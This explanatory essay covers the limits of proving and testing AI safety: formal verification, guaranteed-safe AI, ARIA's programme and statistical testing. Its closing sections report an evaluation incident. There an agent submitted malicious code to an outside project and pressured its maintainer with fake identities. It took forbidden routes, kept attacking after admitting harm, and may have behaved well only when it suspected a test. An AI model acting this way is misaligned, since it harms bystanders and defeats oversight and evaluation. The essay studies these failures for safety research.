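*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people usually want to know about one particular program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can decide every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

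CSER also replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is less convincing now, because a coding agent's job is mostly to run programs it has just written. But Rice's theorem only rules out checkers that always give an answer and are always right. A company could use a checker that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer, and let its agent run only the programs the checker approves. This would block some harmless programs, just as CaMeL blocks some harmless tasks. The company could also run everything the agent writes on a machine with no access to the bank, so that no program could empty the account and nobody would have to analyse the programs.

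People cannot prove that a language model's answers are harmless because nobody understands its billions of parameters and nobody has written an exact specification of "harmless". Rice's theorem isn't the main difficulty here either, because a model uses a fixed number of calculations to produce each token, so the calculation for each token always finishes.

### A limit from complexity

Hasan (2026) derives a different limit in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because usually no program much shorter than the full list of results can print them.

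Hasan turns each use of an AI into a string *x*, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output should follow. He then takes any fixed system of proof that never proves anything false. He shows that once *n* is large enough, the system cannot prove any statement of this form:

> *x* complies with the policy, and the complexity of *x* is greater than *n*.

If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find the first one of a statement like this, and print the *x* in it. The program would need to contain only the rules of proof and *n*, which takes few symbols to write down even when it is huge. So a program much shorter than *n* would print *x*, although the system had proved that no such program exists.

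This proof is sound, but it doesn't support Hasan's stronger conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. The theorem is about proving both that a case is compliant and that it is complex, but a verifier only needs to prove that it is compliant. Suppose a bank's policy limits transfers to $1,000, and an agent sends $50 with a million random characters in the comment field. The random characters make the case extremely complex, but a program can certify it by comparing 50 with 1,000. If a program can always check a policy, it can certify every compliant case, however complex.

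Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output, which a simple program can then check. This is often a good idea, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But it doesn't remove the limit he describes, because an attached proof also has to be written in some proof system. If that proof system can't prove that a case is compliant, nobody can attach a proof in it.

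### Programs built to be proved

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, but some programs are much easier to prove things about than others. For example, suppose two short programs each start with a positive whole number. The first keeps subtracting 1 and stops when it reaches 0. The second repeatedly halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. It is easy to see why the first always stops. The second comes from a question that Lothar Collatz raised in the 1930s, and mathematicians worked for more than eighty years without finding out whether it always stops.

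A programmer who needs to show that her program will stop should therefore write one like the first. Klein and colleagues designed seL4 this way. They worked out the design and the proof together, and avoided features of C that make programs hard to reason about, such as calling functions through pointers. Anyone verifying a finished kernel would have had to deal with whatever its programmers had found convenient. The possibility of proof is therefore a reason to favor safety by design, and specifically safety that builders *understand*. A program is easy to prove safe when there is a short reason why it is safe, and the easiest way to make sure there is such a reason is to know it before writing the program.

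Engineers can add a provable part, such as the dose check or the bank's ten-line limit on transfers, to a finished product, but they need control over the rest of the product. If the pharmacy tool's old software can send orders in six different ways, they will have to rebuild some of it before the proof is useful.

Trained models are at the other extreme, because nothing in ordinary training favours parameters that people can prove things about. A developer who wants a proof afterwards is in much the same position as Rice's checker, which has to deal with whatever program it receives. A proof may still be possible, and researchers have proved some properties of small neural networks. But she can't count on one as Klein could, because he had helped design his code for that purpose.

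## Guaranteed safe AI: designing systems so that safety can be proved

Developers may be able to prove something about a model's effects on the world even if they cannot prove anything about its billions of parameters. The engineers who shielded the hot-water tank did this on a small scale, using safety rules, a description of the tank, and a program that checked the agent's choices against both. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building the same three parts around much more capable AI systems acting in much larger environments. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark are among the co-authors.

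### World model, specification and verifier

In their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee, which developers produce from three components:

- a **world model**, which predicts how the system's outputs would affect its environment
- a **safety specification**, which states exactly which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

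Ordinary program verification can only prove claims about a program's inputs and outputs, for example that the pharmacy's dose check never approves an order above 500 milligrams. Adding a world model lets engineers try to verify claims about outcomes, for example that no patient will receive an overdose.

Each component can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give each its own scale:

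| Component | Bottom of the scale | Part of the way up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Level 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Level 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Level 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
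| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 4: a tool that automatically searches for inputs that make the system fail | Level 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They want a verifier at level 8 or above, where developers can at least calculate how much they have left to check. Standard test suites reach only level 2. A high score on one scale doesn't make up for a low score on another. A short, readable proof about a trained simulator that nobody understands would combine a level 10 verifier with a level 1 world model, so people would have little reason to rely on the proof.

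World models often have to include people, whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things that people might do, without saying how likely each one is. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever of those things people do.

### Balancing an electricity grid

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, describes the failure across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, which lasted ten hours and led to at least eight deaths. Operators guard against blackouts by keeping spare power stations running, often on gas, even when there is plenty of wind. Balancing supply and demand costs Britain's National Grid more than £3 billion a year. An AI controller might manage with less spare capacity, but operators would need a good reason to trust it. Dalrymple's plan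 for giving them one works roughly like this:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a world model that describes the physical limits of the grid and the conditions it may face.
2. They write the specification, with rules such as never letting the voltage fall below a set level and always keeping a certain number of minutes of backup power.
3. An AI produces a controller, together with a proof that the controller will obey the rules in all the conditions that the world model allows.
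4. A separate program checks the proof, and the operators install the controller only if the proof passes.
5. While the controller is running, a monitor compares the real grid with the world model. If they diverge, a simpler backup system can take over.

The calculation behind such a proof may be easy. Suppose that a grid can supply 36 gigawatts, that demand over the next half-hour will be at most 32, and that the controller proposes switching off a 1-gigawatt gas plant. According to the world model, wind power could drop by up to 2 gigawatts, and the largest power station, which supplies 1.2, could fail. In the worst case, the grid would have 36 − 1 − 2 − 1.2 = 31.8 gigawatts, which is too little, so the gas plant has to stay on. If the largest drop in wind power under the world model were only 1.5 gigawatts, the worst case would be 32.3, and the controller could switch the plant off.

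The subtraction is sound, but its result depends on the figure for the wind, which comes from weather records and engineers' judgement. If the engineers choose a larger figure to be safe, the controller has to keep more gas plants running, which is the expense it was meant to reduce.

The guarantee covers one controller on one grid, so it is a system-level claim. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require that the AI be built in a particular way, or that anybody understand it, as long as the verifier can check it. A company that moved the controller to another country would need a new world model and a new proof. The verifier can also check each action just before the system takes it, in which case the guarantee covers single outputs.

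The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project works on AI for managing small devices at the edges of the electricity grid. It reports that power companies have not adopted such methods, despite their success in other fields, because the methods lack safety guarantees.

### Proof-carrying code and chips that demand it

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, had already made a much stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that mathematical proof is the only path to artificial general intelligence that people can be sure of controlling. No machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They expect hostile AIs to find the weaknesses in any system that lacks a proof of safety.

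Their plan mostly keeps neural networks out of the finished product. Networks would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof that it is safe. Powerful chips would run only code that has such a proof. In one of their scenarios, terrorists want to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. They would fail at every step, because the design software, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety to operate.

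In this plan, the guarantee covers programs and machines, but rarely a trained model. It can also cover an output, if an AI that nobody understands must supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro thought that the hardest steps would be writing the code and proving it correct, and AI has become much better at both. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs. The rate was 44% in Rust with a tool called Verus, and 27% in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs. On the narrower task of verification alone, the success rate in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Models have improved further since those tests.

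But Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write them with help from AI. They start with easier requirements, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, and put off formalising harder ones, such as not driving humanity extinct.

It is also unclear how much of what neural networks do could be rewritten as ordinary code. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, doubts in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If it doesn't, companies will have a strong reason to keep using networks, and the plan will depend on every maker of powerful chips refusing to let them.

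Whether proof is the *only* path depends on how much certainty people demand. Nobody can be completely sure that an AI will stay under control without a proof, but as Fetzer argued, a proof can't provide complete certainty about a physical machine either. Once people accept less than certainty, they have to compare proof with other methods case by case.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

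Bengio wants a guarantee about the trained model itself, the Scientist AI Predictor, whose training never rewards a forecast for its effects on the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about how likely this training is to produce a dangerous model.

The training data keep facts separate from claims. If a doctor wrote in 1950 that smoking was harmless, the data record that the doctor wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it was true. It is meant to give the same probabilities as an ideal reasoner with the same data and starting assumptions. Developers also must not choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after people used its forecasts.

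Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The theorem limits the chance of this:

> P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose we sort all possible Predictors into groups that do about equally well on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

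The argument is mainly about why *C* and *R* should be small. Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that would require either very large errors or many errors that fit together. Suppose a Predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating the danger in 40 separate answers. If it had an independent 50% chance of doing so in each answer, the chance of it doing so in all 40 would be about one in a trillion. Training doesn't reward this pattern of errors, so Bengio and colleagues see no reason for it to become much more common.

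This example assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for neural networks. A single mistaken idea, such as that a class of chemicals is harmless, could distort hundreds of answers in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues' result doesn't require independent errors, but it does require such patterns to be rare, which they have argued but not measured. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, mentions experiments that could test the assumptions. It describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

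This guarantee applies to the model, or more exactly to the process that trains it. It also involves a small part of the system, a guardrail that withholds any answer to which the Predictor itself assigns too high a risk. Under the theorem, a Predictor is dangerous only if it would do harm even with this guardrail in place. The theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, honest mistakes, or agents that developers build around it.

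It also can't correct for what the data leave out. An honest Predictor trained on everything physicists knew in early 1954 might well have forecast 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test.

LawZero wants to use the Predictor to check the actions of other AI systems. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the same kind of mathematics could also produce an agent with guarantees. Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, lists a related 2025 result among its research. The result puts an upper limit on the probability that a single action will break a safety rule when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. The method searches for cautious theories that still fit the evidence, and a guardrail could then reject an action because one plausible theory predicts harm. This guarantee applies to an output, and the researchers say they still have problems to solve before the method becomes a practical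 guardrail.

### Can anyone describe the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, thinks the necessary world models are out of reach. Proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules, and biology and chemistry have nothing like a complete set. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original framework, quotes his example of the Perseverance Mars rover in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Engineers verified the onboard software that landed the rover, but their guarantee covered only the program's internal design, not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson adds that predicting a physical process requires detailed measurements of its starting state, which people rarely have.

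Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws that govern everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers can choose designs that are easy to prove things about. The point about physics is weaker than it sounds, because Dalrymple and colleagues, Omohundro among them, admit that even perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, which also depends on what human cells are like. The point about design is better, and Klein's work on seL4 supports it, but it applies only to things that engineers build. Engineers can redesign parts of a grid to make it more predictable, but they can't redesign the human body or the person using a chatbot.

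Ammann replies that a world model has to be *sound* but doesn't have to be *complete*. A model is sound if every claim in it is true, and complete if it contains every truth. A model containing only the claim that a machine will stay below 50 degrees can be sound without predicting the machine's temperature. Similarly, the world model in the grid example only sets an upper limit on how much the wind will drop. A guarantee therefore doesn't require a model that captures the whole world, which Dickson is right to say is impossible. The engineers still have to find out whether their limit is high enough, and they can't do this by proof alone.

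The disagreement is sharpest about DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to make only sequences that are proven safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests a cruder test for viruses, which would check every protein in the virus against the proteins on the surface of human cells to see whether any could let the virus in. The test would be sound but far from complete, because it would also block some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that it is too hard for now. It would also miss harms that don't involve a virus, such as poisons. Dalrymple and colleagues give a more modest example, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much more realistic, but it doesn't cover pathogens nobody has thought of yet.

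Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the framework more broadly, saying "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent the time directly working out what could go wrong.

But moving a problem can make it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Engineers also understand power lines far better than they understand the parameters of a neural network, so for a grid the move is probably worthwhile. For a chatbot, the move makes the problem harder, because the world model would have to include the minds of the people who read the chatbot's answers. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots. She recommends it for grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well,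 and hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad protection. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to remain one method among several, so he and Ammann disagree mainly about how much to expect from it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. They argue that the most worrying AIs are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such plans should be predictable enough for a good world model. This doesn't quite follow, because a verifier needs a model that covers everything the AI might try, while a hostile AI needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way.

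### One in a million or one in a hundred

Suppose engineers prove that, if their world model is adequate, the grid controller has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout this year. They are 99% confident that the model is adequate. If it isn't, the proof tells them nothing, so for all they have proved, a blackout could be certain. The overall limit is therefore:

> P(blackout) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

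This is about 1%, or 10,000 times the figure in the proof. Proving a lower limit would hardly help, because even a limit of one in a billion would leave the total at about 1%. To reduce the total to two in a million, the engineers would have to be 99.9999% confident in the world model.

The 1% is an upper limit, though, and the real risk may be much lower, because an inadequate model often does no harm. On a quiet night, for example, the grid may have plenty of power to spare even if the wind drops by more than the model allows. If only one inadequate model in 1,000 would lead to a blackout, the total risk is about 11 in a million. But the figure of one in 1,000 doesn't come from the proof, so the engineers need separate evidence for it.

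They should also be careful about taking that evidence from grids that people run. A controller that tries to burn as little gas as possible will operate close to the world model's limits, so small errors in those limits will matter more. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar problem with specifications. A rule that works well as a rough measure of safety can stop working once a powerful AI searches for the easiest way to satisfy it.

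Because the engineers have written down their assumptions, they can also monitor them. If wind power starts to drop faster than the model allows, the monitor can hand control to the backup system before a blackout occurs. If this prevented 99% of the blackouts that an inadequate model would otherwise cause, the limit would fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. But the monitor covers only what its designers thought to measure, and the backup has to take over in time, as it must in the Simplex architecture.

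Confidence in a world model also falls over time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee covering *n* steps will hold in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day and 105,120 a year. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.97% for a day but only about 90% for a year. They therefore suggest that developers might certify a system for a limited period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

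### The British attempt

The largest test of these ideas was to be a £59 million programme at the UK's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's founding plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI operate only within limits that people had agreed on. One team would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs. Another would adapt leading AI models to help write the world models, search for proofs, and train controllers that are easy to verify. Other teams would apply the results, perhaps to balancing the electricity grid. The plan's sample specification set a maximum probability of one in 10,000 that the AI would harm somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

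Dalrymple also hoped a successful demonstration would persuade the world's AI developers to use the most advanced models only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until such systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. He wanted to reach that point within 15 years. He thought developers might agree if they could still earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would bring them.

In June 2025 he was about to fund work on a secure facility for producing these systems, which he called "the central output of all of our research". By November he had cancelled the selection of a machine-learning team, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the abilities the team was supposed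 to develop. He also thought he would probably reject all the applicants.

Ammann had become programme director by May 2026, when she published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*. In it, she moves the £18 million meant for machine learning to the tools and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She starts instead from the problem that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. The tools should let the agents prove that their software is correct. Cybersecurity comes first, and Dalrymple had already suggested a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet. Grid balancing is still a possible demonstration, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, but the programme ends in late 2027.

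The gatekeeper was meant to keep an AI's own actions within limits, whereas a proof about a firewall covers only the firewall. That proof holds even if an untrustworthy AI wrote the code. Ammann has some evidence that such proofs are useful in practice, because verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. But a verified firewall doesn't stop the AI that wrote it from causing harm in other ways.

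ARIA cancelled one part of the work because it expected other companies' models to do the job, not because it had built a gatekeeper that failed. The change is therefore poor evidence against the technical idea, but it isn't evidence for it either, since neither plan reports a provably safe controller running a real grid. The change does count against Dalrymple's political hope, which the programme's director now considers less realistic.

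The choice of cybersecurity also fits Dickson's view that the physical world is the hard part, because a program interacts mostly with other programs, which follow exact rules. Dalrymple gives other reasons for the choice, mainly that AI is changing society sooner than he expected and that results come faster in information technology.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions. She leaves open how far they can rely on AI to help if they aren't sure that it shares their aims. A proof checker will reject a false proof submitted by an AI, but it won't detect a false assumption in a world model the AI proposes, such as that wind power never drops by more than 1.5 gigawatts.

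## What testing can establish about a deployed system

The engineers of a grid controller cannot prove that the wind will never drop faster than their world model allows, so they have to monitor the grid and count how often it does. Developers of chatbots and agents rely on counting even more, because they can rarely prove anything about their models. They run a system many times, record its failures, and infer how often it will fail in use. Statisticians can calculate exactly how much these trials reveal about the failure rate under test conditions, but it is much harder to tell whether the rate will be the same after deployment.

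### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers with a clean record can work out how large *p* would have to be for such a record to have only a 5% chance:

1. Set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
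3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3.
4. So *p* is about 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in *n* tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000. If people use the product ten million times a day, that could mean up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but these tests cannot establish that. Testers would need 30 million clean tests to lower the limit to one failure a day.

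A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Developers often fix the fault and test again, but the fixed system is a new system, so they have to start counting from zero. They also need new test cases, because a system adjusted to pass 3,000 particular cases may do worse on others.

The 95% confidence level describes the testing method rather than the particular product tested. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a product, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 uses. About one of them will get through 3,000 trials without a failure by luck, and the company will want to release that version.

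### A billion hours without a failure

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this kind of reasoning to software that could crash an airliner, for which the usual target was less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that software met this target. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than three centuries.

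Engineers had hoped to avoid this much testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that all of them would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli replied that estimates of how rarely this would happen assume the versions fail independently, and that checking this assumption would take about as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid. Companies face the same problem when they multiply the failure rates of their AI filters to estimate how often all the filters will fail together.

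Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by another route. Suppose that testers start with no idea how often a program fails and treat every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance that the program will run for another *s* hours without one is:

> *t* / (*t* + *s*)

Based on testing alone, a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has a 50% chance of running perfectly for the next 1,000, and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Testers who want to claim more need other evidence, such as how the program was built. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence was ever strong enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

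In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Americans' driving led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

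### Counting crashes on real roads

Waymo's driverless taxis have since driven enough miles on American roads to measure part of what Kalra and Paddock discussed. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025 with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were so few of these crashes. Waymo's figures for the 127 million miles driven up to September 2025 show a reduction of about 90%.

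This is strong evidence about serious injuries but not about deaths alone. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused between one and two deaths over 127 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would have been consistent with a true rate of up to 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate.

Waymo's figures measure a whole system in its deployment context, including the cars, their sensors, the remote support staff and the streets where Waymo chose to operate. They don't show how the same driving software would perform in another firm's van or on icy roads in Norway. They also combine miles from many versions of the software, so a fault in the newest version might hardly affect the total. Waymo did the analysis itself, although US regulators require it to report crashes.

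Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers partly because people generally notice serious crashes, and governments have long recorded how often human drivers have them. When a chatbot gives somebody bad medical advice, there may be no record of the harm, and nobody knows how often human advisers would give bad advice in the same conversations. Waymo also had to put its cars on public roads to get these figures, but for a failure that must never happen even once, such as helping somebody start a pandemic, developers need the evidence before deployment.

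### What has to match

Evidence from before deployment is useful only if the test resembles the deployment. For a language model, at least seven things have to match:

| What has to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer updates the model after the test |
| Prompts | The testers leave out the product's standing instructions |
| Tools | The tested chatbot could only talk, but the product can make payments |
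| Safeguards | The testers switch off filters that the product uses, or the other way round |
| Users | Adults tested the product, but children use it |
| Adversaries | The testers tried a fixed list of attacks, but criminals invent new ones |
| The model's belief about whether it is being tested | The model behaves well because it suspects a test |

Nobody has counted how often each mismatch has invalidated a safety claim. Prompts and tools probably differ most often, because every company that builds on a model writes its own instructions and connects its own software. The effects can be large, as Cartagena's experiments with prompts and the toy bank's transfer tool showed. When Anthropic assessed its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, it found problems in some areas of child safety and largely fixed them by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. A company that built a children's tutor on the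 same model with its own prompt would not get this fix.

Versions also change quickly. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, and by November Anthropic had made two successors. But testers can deal with new versions, prompts and tools by testing the product exactly as customers will use it and retesting it after each change. They have much less control over what attackers will invent or what the model will believe.

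OpenAI has tried to measure how well test results predict a model's behaviour after release. Its researchers gave new models real conversations that people had had with earlier ones, and counted how often the new models misbehaved. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded in advance its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the wider study used about 1.3 million conversations, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might be 15. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of about ten. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted in 92% of cases whether a behaviour would become more or less common.

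Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so the company also made forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Of these forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. OpenAI measured both rates with all of the product's safeguards running, so it was comparing whole systems.

These are good results for ordinary faults, but the rule of three still applies. Even 1.3 million conversations without a failure would be consistent with up to about 23 failures a day in a product used ten million times a day. The method also relies on future users making much the same requests as past users, and people searching for a new attack will make different ones. Testing agents this way requires simulating what their tools would have returned. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calls the realism of these simulated results a central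 challenge, though one that researchers can probably overcome.

### A hacking test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran an exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers left the agents connected to the internet so they could download tools. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure everything the models could do.

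The exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project, then used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The testers had allowed the internet access that the agent used, so it had not escaped from anything.

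Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) went wrong. If the runs had been independent, the true rate under these conditions would probably lie between about 11% and 35%, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

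The rate also depends on how the testers set up the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions put the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The instructions also didn't explicitly tell agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. AISI does not think these mistakes fully explain the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

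### What the incident shows about the model

An attack in a single run was enough to refute any claim that Mythos 5 never attacks bystanders, while no number of clean runs could have proved it. In this respect, a failure is much more informative than a pass. But one failure doesn't show whether the main cause was the model or an unusual set of circumstances.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating the incident with simulated tools. Long-running agents periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers edited the model's summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would do harm.

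After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not part of the task. But after 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Unlike the model in the phishing example, Mythos 5 had the relevant facts and could state them when asked, but they didn't change what it did. Giving it more context would therefore not have reliably solved the problem.

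Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons to believe that the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed to a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In some answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, although the date was correct. Every reason the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that would let the model continue its task. The researchers suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that helps a model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning is sound, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

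The team then tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the other six. The behaviour was therefore not limited to AISI's original exercise, but results from hacking challenges are weak evidence of how Mythos 5 would behave as a tutor or in a pharmacy.

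### What it shows about the product

AISI warns that its set-up does not reflect how companies offer these models to the public. Fable 5, the version on general release, has the cyber safeguards that the testers switched off. Mythos 5 is available only to invited organisations for defensive security work and ships without Fable 5's safety classifiers, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. The test was therefore closer to what those organisations use than to the public version.

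AISI didn't run the exercise with Fable 5's safeguards on, so it provides no evidence about whether they would have stopped the attack. AISI describes the classifiers as a way to prevent misuse, but in this exercise the model was acting against its users' wishes. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that relies on a model's account of what it is doing can miss problems when that account is wrong.

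The incident provides evidence about AISI's own system, which was the one running. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. But the bad behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had built a monitor to watch the exercise as it ran. The malicious code failed because a person outside AISI was careful. AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases, and that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits.

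### A clean record from a suspicious model

Newer Claude models did much better in the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in one of 300 runs, and Opus 5.5 in none. By the rule of three, Opus 5.5's rate in challenges like these is below 1%. But the researchers ran each scenario three times. If a model tends to do the same thing each time, the 300 runs give little more information than 100 independent runs, and the upper limit is closer to 3%.

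A larger doubt is whether the models believed they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't distinguish better training from better recognition of tests.

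Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, it will misbehave in only 1% of them (10% × 10%). In real use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate will be close to 10%. Now suppose 300 test runs show no misbehavior, but the model suspected a test in 270 of them. Only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. For such runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of misbehavior of 10% (3/30), not 1% (3/300).

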